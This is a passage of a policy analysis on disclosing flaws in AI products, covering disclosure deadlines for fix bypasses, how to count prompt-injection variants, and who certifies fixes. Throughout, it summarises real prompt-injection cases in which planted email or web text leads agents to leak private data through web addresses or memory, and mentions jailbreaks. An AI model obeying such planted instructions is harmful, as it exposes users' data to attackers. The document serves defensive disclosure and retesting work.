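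These terms require fairly little of the vendor. It wouldn't have to issue an alert on the day of the change or reveal the exact rule in a filter, and the researcher's later post could serve as the public notice. In return, the researcher could agree to keep the payload private while any older version remained vulnerable. A vendor that fears helping attackers should find this acceptable, because the date of a completed repair is of very little use to an attacker.

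If customers still have something to do after the vendor repairs a flaw, it should notify them before calling the report closed, even if it withholds the technical details. Copilot's incomplete logs and the instructions planted in its memory both remained after the repair, and only the affected customers could decide how to respond.

Replacing a model is enough to close a report if the vendor has withdrawn the old model from every product and API, and attacks adapted to the new one fail. A restriction in code that applies to every model would also be enough. If the vendor has done neither, "not reproducible on the current version" is more accurate than "fixed", and the report should stay open for the versions people can still use.

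Neither side can promise that a later update won't bring the flaw back. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends treating model updates as security-relevant events and checking after each one that existing protections still hold. A vendor could add the reported attack and variants of it to its regression tests. The researcher could then accept closure on the understanding that the vendor will reopen the report if the same attack works again.

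If the vendor won't answer, the researcher can still publish the dates between which the attack stopped working. For example, users who read that "the attack last worked on 3 March and failed in every attempt from 17 March" would know that they were exposed until at least 3 March. They wouldn't know whether the vendor repaired the flaw, replaced the model or restricted the researcher's account.

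## Whether a variant restarts the disclosure clock

Suppose a vendor fixes a flaw on day 40 of a 90-day deadline, and on day 55 the researcher gets past the fix with an altered attack. The vendor may see this as a new flaw that it deserves time to repair, while the researcher may think the vendor has known about the weakness for 55 days and has 35 left. Several organisations that report flaws have rules for this situation, which lead to publication dates up to 90 days apart.

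### Project Zero adds the variant to the old report

Until the end of 2019, Project Zero's researchers could either file an incomplete fix as a separate vulnerability or add it to the existing report. A separate report effectively gave the vendor another 90 days. Sophos' *Google's Project Zero highlights patch quality with policy tweak* cites Microsoft in 2017 as an example.

Willis ended that choice in the 2020 policy. Project Zero would tell the vendor how the fix had failed and add the details to the existing report, without setting a new deadline. If the report was already public, the new details would be public too.

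Willis lists the rule among the elements that the 2021 policy carried over from 2020, but the new wording covers any "variant of a previously reported Project Zero bug". That is broader than an incomplete fix, because a researcher can find a variant before the vendor has fixed anything. The rule applies only when Project Zero itself finds the variant, which leaves open how to treat variants found by others.

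The variant rule probably still applies, although Project Zero's current policy page mentions neither variants nor incomplete fixes, and its FAQ (Google Project Zero, 2019) doesn't repeat the rule. Willis (2025) wrote that the team's latest trial "maintains our existing 90+30 policy", and the variant rule was part of that policy when it began. Project Zero has not withdrawn the rule in any of these documents.

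Google Project Zero's public list of reports, *Reporting Transparency*, is not enough to confirm this. Each report on the list has its own 90-day deadline. For example, two reports to Apple from 30 October 2026 both have a deadline of 28 January 2027. But Project Zero would not need a new entry for a variant it had added to an old report.

### Shorter deadlines for failed patches

The Zero Day Initiative, run by the security company Trend Micro, buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, who normally get 120 days to fix them. In August 2022 it introduced a shorter deadline for flaws that result from a faulty or incomplete patch. Gorenc (2022), in *New Disclosure Timelines for Bugs Resulting from Incomplete Patches*, complained that patches were getting worse and vendors were communicating less about them. Customers had to spend money applying a patch and then its replacement.

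Faulty or incomplete patches also meant that the Zero Day Initiative paid repeatedly. Its communications manager, Dustin Childs, told IT Brew that 10–20% of the bugs it bought came from such patches. He hoped shorter deadlines would encourage vendors to "get it right the first time", according to TechTarget's *Zero Day Initiative launches new bug disclosure timelines* (2022).

The Zero Day Initiative's *Disclosure Policy* still has three lengths:

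- 30 days for a critical flaw if attackers are exploiting it or are about to
- 60 days for a critical or high-severity flaw if the original patch gives some protection and exploitation is not imminent
- 90 days for every other flaw that results from a faulty patch

Under this wording, if a patch for a critical flaw gives no protection but exploitation isn't imminent, the flaw falls into the last group, and the vendor gets 30 days more than it would for a partly successful patch. The initiative presumably didn't intend this, and could avoid it by treating exploitation as imminent whenever a patch gives no protection.

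The security firm Rapid7's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure (CVD) Policy* is stricter. It normally allows 60 days, but when a vendor wrongly believes it has fixed a flaw, Rapid7 may publish the details immediately or up to 45 days after telling CERT/CC. Rapid7 tells the vendor and CERT/CC at the same time, and reserves a new CVE number that refers to the old one, because reusing a number confuses the systems that companies use to track flaws (Rapid7, 2022). A bypass can therefore get a new number without the vendor getting the usual 60 days to fix it.

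Rapid7 has a separate category for hosted products, where it expects a vendor's fix to be "the end of it". Comet and ChatGPT were each fixed repeatedly, which shows that this expectation fits AI products poorly. If a flaw belongs to two of Rapid7's special categories, the shorter timeline applies, so the timeline for a bypass in a hosted product should still be at most 45 days.

### One bypass under each rule

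The table uses the example from the start of the section, with a report on day 0, a fix on day 40 and a bypass reported on day 55. It assumes that the vendor hasn't stopped the bypass by the publication date and that nobody grants an extension.

| Rule | Details of the bypass become public | Time the vendor has after hearing of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Project Zero, if the failed fix earns the 30-day window | Day 70 | 15 days |
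| Project Zero, if it does not | Day 90 | 35 days |
| Rapid7's rule for bypasses | Day 55 to day 100 | 0 to 45 days |
| Zero Day Initiative, 30-day deadline | Day 85 | 30 days |
| Zero Day Initiative, 60-day deadline | Day 115 | 60 days |
| Zero Day Initiative, 90-day deadline | Day 145 | 90 days |
| A new report with a 90-day deadline | Day 145 | 90 days |

Project Zero's rule gives two possible publication dates because its policy doesn't specify whether a failed fix counts as a fix. If it does, publication comes on day 70, 30 days after the fix on day 40. If it doesn't, the original deadline of day 90 applies. The question didn't arise until 2021, when Project Zero made the publication date depend on the fix again but kept its rule on variants.

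Day 90 is the more sensible publication date. The report would have stayed private until then if the vendor had done nothing, so it would be strange to publish a working bypass 20 days earlier because the vendor had tried to fix the flaw. Waiting until day 90 also gives the vendor a reason to try again. A second fix that worked on day 80 would presumably qualify for the 30-day window, moving publication to day 110.

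The Zero Day Initiative's deadlines for bypasses are shorter than its usual 120 days, but they run from the report of the bypass, so they don't always bring publication forward. If a researcher reports the bypass 55 days after the first report, a 60-day deadline ends five days before the first report's ordinary deadline, while a 90-day deadline ends 25 days after it. A 90-day deadline gives the vendor more time whenever the researcher reports the bypass after day 30.

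Project Zero's rule can be much harsher than it looks in the table, depending on timing. If the original report had become public on day 70 and the researcher had found the bypass on day 75, the vendor would have had no time to fix the bypass before it was disclosed publicly.

If the researcher files the bypass as a new report, the first report would still become public on day 70 under the 90+30 policy, because the vendor had apparently fixed the flaw. Attackers could learn from it where to look while the second report stayed private for up to another 75 days. To prevent this, the researcher would have to delay the first report too, but a vendor could then gain time on both by shipping a weak patch.

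### Bounty rules decide who gets paid

Bounty platforms also have rules about bypasses and duplicates, but these cover rewards, not publication dates. Under HackerOne's *Detailed Platform Standards*, a bypass of the fix for a report that the vendor has marked "Resolved" counts as a new report and earns a new bounty.

One of HackerOne's examples closely resembles a filter in an AI product. A researcher reports that a web page can run an attacker's script. The vendor blocks the reported input with a firewall rule but doesn't change the page, and the researcher finds another input that works. HackerOne expects the vendor to pay the same bounty again and repair the underlying vulnerability, so it treats the second report as new even though it concerns the same flaw.

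Bugcrowd's *Introduction to Bug Bounty Duplicates* uses a different test, which is whether fixing one flaw removes the need to fix the other. Ten database injection flaws in different parts of an application usually need ten repairs, so they should earn ten rewards. If all 50 pages of a site lack protection against forged requests, one change may protect them all, in which case only the first report earns a reward. Any page the change misses then counts as a new finding. Bugcrowd applies the test to the application's code because it regards a firewall rule as a "half-measure" that someone will eventually get around.

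Under another HackerOne rule, a vendor that receives many similar reports pays for the first three in full and may then give a single bonus for the rest, unless a later report contains information that changes the repair.

AI vendors' rules leave them considerable discretion. In the May 2026 version of its main bounty policy, Anthropic pays one bounty for "multiple vulnerabilities" that share one underlying issue. It says it is working on a broader repair for attacks that get past the permission prompt in Claude Code. Researchers may still report such attacks, but Anthropic will probably close the reports as duplicates if the planned repair would cover them. The policy gives no date for that repair, and researchers may not disclose anything until Anthropic confirms in writing that they can.

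Google took a similar approach with its coding tool Antigravity. Willison (2025) reports that Google listed data theft and code execution by prompt injection through the browser agent as "known issues". Google would not reward new reports of either issue while it worked on them both.

OpenAI (2025) asks researchers to keep a flaw private while it works on a fix, and will coordinate a publication date once a "solution or sufficient mitigation" is in place. Its policy doesn't cover whether a bypass of the fix reopens the first report. OpenAI generally doesn't reserve CVE numbers for flaws on its own servers, so a bypass may have no public number linking it to the earlier flaw.

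### Old for payment and new for publication

These gaps let a vendor describe the same variant in two ways. On day 55, it could close the report as a duplicate and pay nothing because the variant shares a cause with the first flaw. On day 90, when the researcher wants to publish, it could refuse, saying its engineers heard of this attack only 35 days ago. The first position resembles Anthropic's rule on bounties and the second HackerOne's rule on bypasses, although neither company suggests combining them.

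A researcher may also ask for a second bounty because the bypass is new, while keeping the original deadline because the weakness is old. These requests are consistent, because the bounty pays for work, and finding a bypass takes more work, while the deadline limits how long users stay exposed to a weakness the vendor knows about. It is harder to defend a vendor that calls the report a duplicate but restarts the clock, since it has said that it already knew about the weakness.

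The simplest safeguard is to require the vendor to classify a variant the same way for payment and for disclosure. If it closes the variant as a duplicate, the variant should take the date of the original report. If it wants a new deadline, it should accept the variant as a new report and pay for it. The same rule would apply when a vendor rejects a report because the flaw is on its list of known issues. Google could reasonably decline to pay for a tenth report of the same leak in Antigravity, but the tenth researcher should not have to wait another 90 days to disclose it.

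A researcher who reports later may not know when the first report arrived, since reports are usually private. The vendor would have to give the date without revealing the earlier researcher's details. Rapid7 ignores duplicates when it sets its own disclosure dates, so a later report from someone else gives the vendor no extra time.

If a vendor pays for every bypass, a researcher who knows three ways to carry out an attack might be tempted to report one, wait for the vendor to mark it "Resolved" and then report the next. HackerOne forbids such stockpiling and suggests a bonus for researchers who include possible bypasses in the first report. The bonus is probably more useful than the ban, which is hard to enforce because a vendor can rarely prove when somebody found an attack.

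A variant that works 40% of the time falls below OpenAI's 50% threshold for prompt injections, so it earns no reward as a new report, but it is still a good reason to reopen the original report.

### Why sameness is harder to judge in an AI product

Bugcrowd's test works well when engineers can point to the code that needs repair. In one of Bugcrowd's examples, a researcher finds 15 pages that can run an attacker's script, but each attack uses one of three parameters. These usually count as three flaws, because fixing the function that handles a parameter fixes every page that uses that parameter.

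A flaw in an AI product often can't be traced to one piece of code. If two differently worded emails make an agent leak data, the vendor might write two filter rules to stop them, use one round of training to make both less effective, or add one restriction on the addresses the agent can open. The number of flaws then depends on which repair the vendor chooses. A researcher outside the company usually can't see that choice, and a vendor could make two reports look separate by writing a narrow rule for each.

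A reworded attack may succeed after a fix for reasons unrelated to its new wording. Because a model's responses vary randomly, the original attack might also have succeeded with a few more tries. Before calling the reworded attack a variant, the researcher should run the original just as many times. If both succeed at about the same rate, the fix has failed against the reported attack itself, and no rule on variants is needed.

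Some vendors and platforms have concluded that AI flaws don't divide into separate bugs. When OpenAI opened its first bug bounty in 2023, Bugcrowd explained that model safety issues were not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). But Thacker (2025), in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, complains that some programme managers treat any two reports with "prompt injection" in the title as duplicates, even if the bugs and their fixes are very different. He wants researchers to name the specific bug instead, such as data theft through an image that the application loads.

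### Four ways to count the same flaw

Radware's ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent attacks on ChatGPT show that whether a variant restarts the disclosure clock depends heavily on what the parties count as one flaw. Both attacks used instructions in an email to make the agent send private data to the attacker's server. In ShadowLeak, the agent wrote the data into a web address, while in ZombieAgent it spelled out the data by opening ready-made addresses in order.

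| Two reports describe the same flaw if they share… | ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent | Consequence for deadlines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The payload | Two flaws, because the emails differed | Any rewording starts a new deadline |
| The technique | Two flaws, because the agent encoded the data differently | Each new trick starts a new deadline |
| The route to the harm | One flaw, because in both cases the data left through web addresses that the agent opened | A new deadline starts only if the attacker gets the data out by another route |
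| The general weakness | One flaw, along with every other prompt injection in ChatGPT | The deadline passed years ago |

Giving each payload its own disclosure deadline is too narrow an approach. Radware sent OpenAI a more reliable version of the ShadowLeak email the day after its first report, and that version would have had a separate deadline. Researchers who sent a vendor better evidence would have to wait longer to disclose.

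Treating all attacks that exploit the same general weakness as one flaw is too broad. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from. If every prompt injection in a product counted as part of the first one reported, the deadline would have expired long ago, and researchers could publish each new attack on the day they found it. That would leave vendors no private time to fix even a repairable mistake that nobody had noticed before.

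Choosing between technique and route is harder. Counting by technique gives OpenAI some credit for its first fix, which did stop the agent from adding data to an address. Counting by route better fits users' needs, because they were exposed to the same kind of theft before and after that fix. It also comes closest to Bugcrowd's test, because the nearest equivalent to a repair in the underlying code is a control on how data leaves, and a broad enough control on web addresses would have stopped both attacks.

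Rehberger's leaks from Google AI Studio are easier to sort by the route the data took than by the technique used. Embrace The Red recounts that when he retested the product, tricks with Markdown, a simple formatting language, worked only sporadically, but asking the model directly for an HTML image tag worked much better. Someone counting by technique might call this a new flaw, but the route was the same, since the product still loaded images from any domain and so could send data to an attacker's server.

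A route can still be described too narrowly or too broadly. "The agent adds private data to a web address" would exclude ZombieAgent, and "private data leaves ChatGPT" would include almost unrelated flaws. The best time to agree on a description is when the researcher files the first report, before either side knows what a bypass will look like. For ShadowLeak, the two companies might have written "text in an email can make the agent reveal mailbox data through the web addresses it opens". ZombieAgent's use of ChatGPT's memory to repeat the attack in later chats would then be a separate flaw, because it needed a separate repair.

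Counting by route is much less useful for jailbreaks. The harm is usually the model's answer, so all jailbreaks that produce dangerous information share a route, and counting by route becomes almost as broad as counting by general weakness. It is better to count jailbreaks by technique. A reworded version of the trick Amazon used on Fable 5 would belong to the old report, but an unrelated trick that got the same answer would count as a new one.

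### What each rule encourages

The strongest reason for keeping the original deadline is that a reset rewards weak patches. Suppose a vendor takes 40 days over each narrow fix, the researcher needs another 15 to bypass it, and every bypass starts a new 90-day deadline. Three bypasses, on days 55, 110 and 165, would move the deadline to day 255, while a vendor that did nothing would face publication on day 90. This can happen even when the vendor acts in good faith, because engineers under pressure may believe that each patch is enough.

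The Zero Day Initiative's shorter deadlines reduce this reward but don't remove it. With the same three bypasses, a 30-day deadline would end on day 195 and a 60-day deadline on day 225. To stop the repetition altogether, a rule needs a final date that later bypasses can't move.

Vendors can fairly object that keeping the original deadline sometimes leaves them almost no time to fix a flaw they could not have expected. Radware reported ZombieAgent 100 days after ShadowLeak and eight days after making ShadowLeak public. If Radware had followed Project Zero's rule and counted the two as one flaw, it would have published ZombieAgent immediately. Anyone could then have copied the attack during the 81 days OpenAI took to fix it.

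A very short deadline can also produce another weak patch. Jerry Murphy of the research firm Nemertes said in an article by Hurley (2022) that when companies feel they must release a fix immediately, they give up some of the testing that a slower process would include. A vendor that has already shipped a patch that was too narrow is the most likely to be in this position.

There is little direct evidence on which rule produces better patches. Gorenc reported that vendors became faster overall after the Zero Day Initiative cut its standard deadline from 180 days to 120, which suggests that they respond to deadlines but doesn't show whether their patches improved. He also promised to track failed patches and adjust the new deadlines if necessary. The current policy has the same three deadlines as in 2022, which could mean that they work well or only that nobody has found a reason to change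 them.

### A short deadline for a hosted service

A shorter deadline is a better compromise for hosted AI products than for most installed software, because the vendor can change its servers without waiting for users to install an update. Zenity used something close to a shorter deadline with Perplexity. When Zenity reported the Comet bypass, its extension left Perplexity 23 days, and Perplexity shipped the second patch in 15.

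OpenAI fixed ZombieAgent on 16 December, 81 days after Radware reported it. Both a 30-day deadline (26 October) and a 60-day deadline (25 November) would have passed before the fix, though OpenAI might have moved faster with a deadline approaching. Radware was still asking for an update a month after its report, so OpenAI may have spent only some of the 81 days working on the fix, but an outsider can't tell how many.

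The Zero Day Initiative's three disclosure deadlines can't simply carry over to hosted AI products, because the deadlines depend on whether exploitation is happening or imminent. Often only the vendor has the logs that would show this, and it benefits from denying it. It would be safer to assume that exploitation is imminent once the original attack is public, since readers may only need to reword the attack.

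A workable rule would keep the original deadline for a variant that uses the same route, but guarantee the vendor at least 30 days from the report of the first bypass. In the example with a bypass on day 55, publication would stay on day 90, since 35 days remain. A bypass on day 80 would move publication to day 110. Later bypasses by the same route would not move the date again, so the vendor could not gain more time with a series of weak patches. A flaw that uses a different route would get its own full deadline.

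Thirty days may be too short to redesign how an agent handles web addresses, but it is long enough to switch off the feature that the attack uses. If the vendor does that for all users, the researcher can wait for the redesign without leaving anyone exposed to that attack. Further delay then mostly harms the vendor, whose customers are missing a feature, so the vendor has a good reason to finish the repair.

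## Who should certify that a flaw is fixed

Under any rule about variants and deadlines, someone has to decide whether the vendor's change was good enough. At present, the vendor usually decides. The reporter, an independent coordinator or a public body could decide instead, but they normally see less of the product, and each has its own interests.

| Judge | Evidence it has | Gain from "fixed" | Gain from "not fixed" | Possible check |
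| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vendor | The change itself, the logs and every version in use | A closed report and better publicity | A longer silence, if the researcher has promised to wait for a fix | Retests by outsiders |
| Reporter | Outputs from its own accounts | Often, permission to publish | A second finding and perhaps a second bounty | Published counts that others can try to repeat |
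| Coordinator | Whatever the two sides hand over | Goodwill from vendors, who may fund it | More casework | Published reasons and a right of appeal |
| Public body | Sometimes unreleased versions and internal data | Continued access, if access is voluntary | A stronger case for its own powers | Legislators, courts and outside experts |

### The vendor and the reporter

Only the vendor's engineers know what they changed and whether every server has the change. But the vendor gains the most from closing a report early. It can also be wrong about its own product, as OpenAI's bounty programme was when it first closed Uzonyi's report.

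Some vendors may prefer to have no record of a flaw, and a vendor that never opens a case doesn't have to certify a fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a warning from legal scholars that a developer who documents its models' risks may help people who later sue it for negligence. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed the AI company SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, evidence of a universal jailbreak, including redacted answers about building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

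The reporter can test a fix with less work than any other outsider, having already built a working attack. According to *UK government releases toolkit to easily disclose vulnerabilities*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to keep the finder informed, partly because the finder may then be able to retest the product and confirm the fix. That advice is about software in general, but retesting has worked for AI products too, and Zenity, Brave and Tenable each caught an inadequate fix this way.

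People who report flaws have mixed motives. A security firm can get more publicity by showing that a fix failed, while a researcher who isn't allowed to publish until the flaw is fixed has a reason to accept a weak fix.

### Panels and public bodies

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) argue in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that a vendor should not be the only judge of whether a flaw exists, especially when nobody else can verify it. They propose a panel of independent adjudicators to hear appeals from reporters whose submissions the vendor has rejected. Because the panel could examine the vendor's confidential data without sharing it with the reporter, the panel would have better evidence than the reporter has.

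The panel would judge each report against the vendor's model card, which describes the system's purpose and limits. This makes disputes easier to settle, but a vendor could keep a weakness out of the process by listing it as known and unfixable. Cattell and colleagues designed the panel to decide whether a flaw is real. It could hear disputes about fixes in much the same way, but it would need to run tests as well as read submissions.

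They planned to try the process at DEF CON 32, a 2024 hacker conference. Longpre and colleagues write that the event had an independent panel to mediate disputes and showed that structured outside evaluation is feasible at scale. But the conference lasted only a few days, so it can't have tested whether fixes survive later model updates.

Public bodies already do some of this work. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes voluntary collaborations in which the UK institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, help Anthropic and OpenAI find and fix vulnerabilities. These bodies get access that few researchers have. But a company can end a voluntary arrangement, so the testers have a reason to stay on good terms with it. Testers who help design a fix are also partly judging their own work when they approve it. And they may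 be judging something other than whether the flaw is fixed, as when CAISI tested Fable 5 before the US government lifted export controls.

In September 2025 the AI Security Institute and the NCSC published advice on public programmes for reporting "safeguard bypasses", their term for attacks such as jailbreaks. The institute's *From bugs to bypasses* examines how far methods from cybersecurity can help. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* lists the main recommendations. A programme should have a clear scope, and the developer should deal with known weaknesses before launch. Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for example through unique IDs and tools for copying and sharing them.

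None of the recommendations in that list covers retesting after a fix, and the agencies left how to mitigate a discovered weakness for further research. Their advice on reproducing reports would still help a later tester, who needs to know exactly which conversation to repeat. The tester would have to be able to use the ID to look up the model version, account type and settings as well as the text.

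The agencies also warned that sorting and managing reports could take a lot of work, and that a programme doesn't by itself make a model safer. Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* also reports the agencies' point that developers without mature security and disclosure processes may mishandle reported bypasses. Retesting every closed report by hand would add to the work, so vendors have good reason to automate the retesting.

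### Rerunning an attack after the report closes

Cattell and colleagues also propose a way to automate retests. A report would include sample inputs and the outputs the AI system should not have produced. Once the vendor accepted the report, the reporting system would keep this data and rerun the inputs periodically, because a flaw fixed in one version of a model may return in the next.

Suppose an email could make an assistant send a user's private messages to a stranger. The vendor fixes the flaw, the attack fails in 300 attempts, and the report closes. Three months later the vendor prepares a new model. Before the release, a test program would:

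1. set up a fake mailbox that contains the stored email and some invented private messages
2. ask the new model to summarise the mailbox, 300 times
3. check whether any of the invented messages reached a test server
4. compare the result with the success rate that the parties agreed when they closed the report.

If the messages leaked in 15 of the 300 attempts, the vendor could reopen the report before any customer used the new model. To run this test, the program needs the stored email, the mailbox, the assistant's tools and a reliable way to recognise a leak. If the update renames a tool and the test breaks, the program should record the result as inconclusive, as P2Patch does, and not as a pass.

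If the parties agreed to tolerate a success rate of 1%, reopening a report after a single success would cause many false alarms. An attack that works once in 1,000 attempts would succeed at least once in 300 attempts about 26% of the time. With 200 such reports on file, about 52 would reopen at every update, even if nothing had got worse. A threshold of seven successes in 300 attempts would reopen only about 3% of reports with a true rate of 1%, and it would catch a rise to 5% more than 99% of the time. For a very harmful attack, an engineer should still look at every success.

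A European standard from late 2025, ETSI EN 304 223, supports retesting after updates, though it is not itself a legal requirement. Woolslayer (2026) explains in *Europe’s New AI Security Standard* that it requires organisations to rerun evaluations of the models they use and to treat major updates as new releases for security purposes. He also suggests retesting after changes to tools, connectors and safeguards. Woolslayer works for HackerOne, which sells such testing, but the suggestion is sound because a fix can fail without any change to the model.

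A serious weakness of automatic reruns is that a vendor can pass every stored test while altered attacks still work. Cattell and colleagues propose that vendors add reported examples to both their training data and their test data, which would make this more likely. It can happen even if the vendor isn't cheating, as Nasr and colleagues found when they broke defences trained on known attacks.

Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the European Commission's guidance, says that manufacturers covered by that law may not just repeat the same tests. They must regularly review whether new threats or vulnerabilities call for different ones.

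An outside tester could withhold some variants of the original test from the vendor and write new ones for each major update. New variants would be needed because each one appears in the vendor's logs as soon as someone runs it on the live service, and the vendor could then train on it, deliberately or not.

### What FLARE-AI records

Stored attacks are also a target for theft, especially if some of the fixes have failed. Longpre and colleagues mention this danger when they describe FLARE-AI, their open-source tool for reporting AI flaws. By default, FLARE-AI keeps no reports on its servers.

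FLARE-AI deals with an earlier stage, the reporting of flaws. Researchers who find a flaw in several companies' models often have to fill in a different form for each company. With FLARE-AI, they fill in one form with six required fields and up to 30 in all. The tool turns the answers into a report that other software can read, and the researcher can download it or send it to any of several recipients, including AI developers, databases of AI incidents, CERT/CC and the US cybersecurity agency CISA.

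A FLARE-AI report can record that a flaw is fixed, because it supports a CISA format whose statuses include "remediated". Recipients can also send status updates to the reporter and the coordinators. But Longpre and colleagues describe no step in which anyone checks the status, so "remediated" means only that somebody chose it. FLARE-AI can't rerun the reported test itself because it keeps no reports.

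The tool could still make verification easier. Its optional fields cover steps to reproduce a flaw, statistical measurements, and session identifiers that help a vendor find the right logs. CERT/CC or another recipient could store these details securely and use them for later tests. The tool would need a separate status for each vendor, since companies can respond differently to the same report, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity did to LayerX's attack.

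### A clearinghouse with published repair times

In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave proposed a more ambitious institution, a clearinghouse for jailbreaks modelled on CERT/CC. It would accept reports all year from people whose identity it had checked, grade the reports by a common standard, and notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a time-limited embargo long enough to allow a fix. Companies could also use it to share data for training their filters. After the embargo, it would help researchers publish, pay them from a fund the companies contributed to, and release figures on how common and severe jailbreaks were and how long each model's developer took to fix them.

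The published repair times would put pressure on slow companies, but they could also reward narrow fixes. For example, one company might block the reported prompt on day 2, let a variant through on day 10, and not stop the variants until day 60. A second company might deploy nothing until day 20 but then deploy a fix that holds. If the clearinghouse counted the first block as the fix, it would report two days for the first company and 20 for the second, although the first left its users exposed for much longer.

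Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't specify who would confirm a fix or which event would end the timing. The clearinghouse could avoid the problem by publishing the time to the first block, the time to the last change needed and the share of reports it had to reopen. It would have to keep testing each reported flaw for a set period, perhaps six months, so that companies with recent reports didn't look better because nobody had found a variant yet.

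Funding from AI companies could make the clearinghouse reluctant to offend them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposal suggests a remedy in a shorter-term measure that would let researchers appeal to an independent expert when a company grades their jailbreak as minor. The company could overrule the expert only if its leadership signed off, and published statistics would include these decisions. The same procedure would suit disputes over closing a report, because a company could still close one against the tester's advice but could not do so quietly.

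They also want confidentiality agreements to let researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a reasonable period has passed. The time limit works like a disclosure deadline, so less depends on who certifies the fix.

### The European deadline for a final report

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), which sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU, already ties a reporting deadline to something close to a fix. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a corrective measure becoming available. A researcher's demonstration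 doesn't trigger these requirements unless attackers are also exploiting the flaw.

The law fits hosted AI products awkwardly. Orrick explains that it covers software supplied for users to run on their side, and that software which users only access remotely is regularly outside it. But the law also covers a manufacturer's remote processing if the product needs it to perform one of its functions. Its recitals give the example of a mobile app that depends on a service developed by the app's maker. Applied to AI products, these rules probably work as follows:

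| Product | Probable position under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| --- | --- |
| A chatbot that people use only through a website | Outside |
| A chatbot's mobile or desktop app | Covered, along with the maker's own servers as far as the app needs them |
| An AI browser such as Comet | Covered, along with the maker's own servers as far as the browser needs them |
| Another company's independently developed model, which an app reaches over the internet | The app is covered, but the other company's service is not part of it |

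The same weakness could therefore be reportable in a chatbot's app but not on its website. A separate EU directive on network security covers cloud services, including software that runs on a provider's servers. The Commission's guidance on scope is not binding. Orrick notes that more guidance may follow on how the law interacts with the EU's AI Act.

A filter would probably be enough to start the 14-day period. Under Article 14, the period starts when "a corrective or mitigating measure is available", according to Springlex (2024), an unofficial online copy of EU law. A filter that makes an attack harder is "mitigating" in the ordinary sense. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* similarly refers to a patch or "workaround". The Commission's page mentions only a corrective measure, which sounds narrower, but it is a summary and the wording of the law should prevail. None of these passages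 mentions filters.

If a vendor switched on a filter on 1 October, its final report would be due by 15 October, even if the filter later proved easy to get around. Meeting that deadline would not certify that the flaw is gone. Article 14 requires the report to describe the vulnerability, its severity and impact, what the vendor knows about any attacker, and the update or other corrective measure, but it does not require retest results.

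Even so, the authorities would get a description of the measure, which researchers often can't obtain. Under Article 17, also on Springlex, notifying the authorities does not by itself increase a company's liability. This may reassure some vendors that are afraid of creating a record, although the facts in the report could still count against them.

### What to write down when a report closes

A vendor and a researcher could agree on a fuller record than the law requires. Only the vendor can supply some of the facts, while the test results are more convincing if they come from somebody else. For the email attack described above, an invented record might look like this:

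| Entry | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Flaw | Text in an email could make the assistant reveal private messages through the web addresses it opened |
| Change | The assistant can no longer open web addresses in a chat that has used the mailbox |
| Layer | Application code, with no change to the model or its filters |
| Date | The change reached the first users on 4 May and the last on 9 May |
| Users and models | Personal and business accounts on the website and mobile apps, with both current models; the API is not included |
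| Original attack | 12 of 20 attempts succeeded in April; none of 300 succeeded from 11 to 20 May |
| Variants | 20 variants, including reworded, translated and image-based versions; none succeeded in 30 attempts each |
| Testers | The reporter repeated the original attack, and a coordinator wrote and ran the variants |
| Reopening | The vendor will rerun both sets after every major update and reopen the report if data leaves by the same route |

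Later testers need to know which layer the vendor changed so they know where to look. If the vendor had added a filter, testers would try new wording. With a restriction in code, they would do better to look for a way to open an address that the restriction misses, or for a chat that the application wrongly treats as never having used the mailbox.

The parties should agree on which kinds of variant to test before testing starts. Otherwise the vendor could choose easy ones, or the researcher could keep trying variants until one worked and report only that one. The record should also give a result for each variant. In the example, 600 attempts with no successes put the average success rate across the 20 variants below about 0.5%, but any single variant could still work nearly 10% of the time.

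The variants can stay private. To prove later which ones it used, the coordinator could publish a hash of the file that lists them, a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered the contents. Most of the other entries would give an attacker little help, so the researcher could publish them as soon as the report closed.

With such a record, the vendor and the researcher don't have to agree on what "fixed" means. They can disagree about whether a filter that stops 98% of attempts is a mitigation or a remediation and still describe the same measured result. If the vendor refuses to supply an entry, the researcher can write "the vendor declined to say" and publish the rest.

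In the example, the report closes only for the website and the apps. The part about the API stays open under its original deadline, and the researcher should withhold the working email until the vendor has fixed the API or the deadline has passed.
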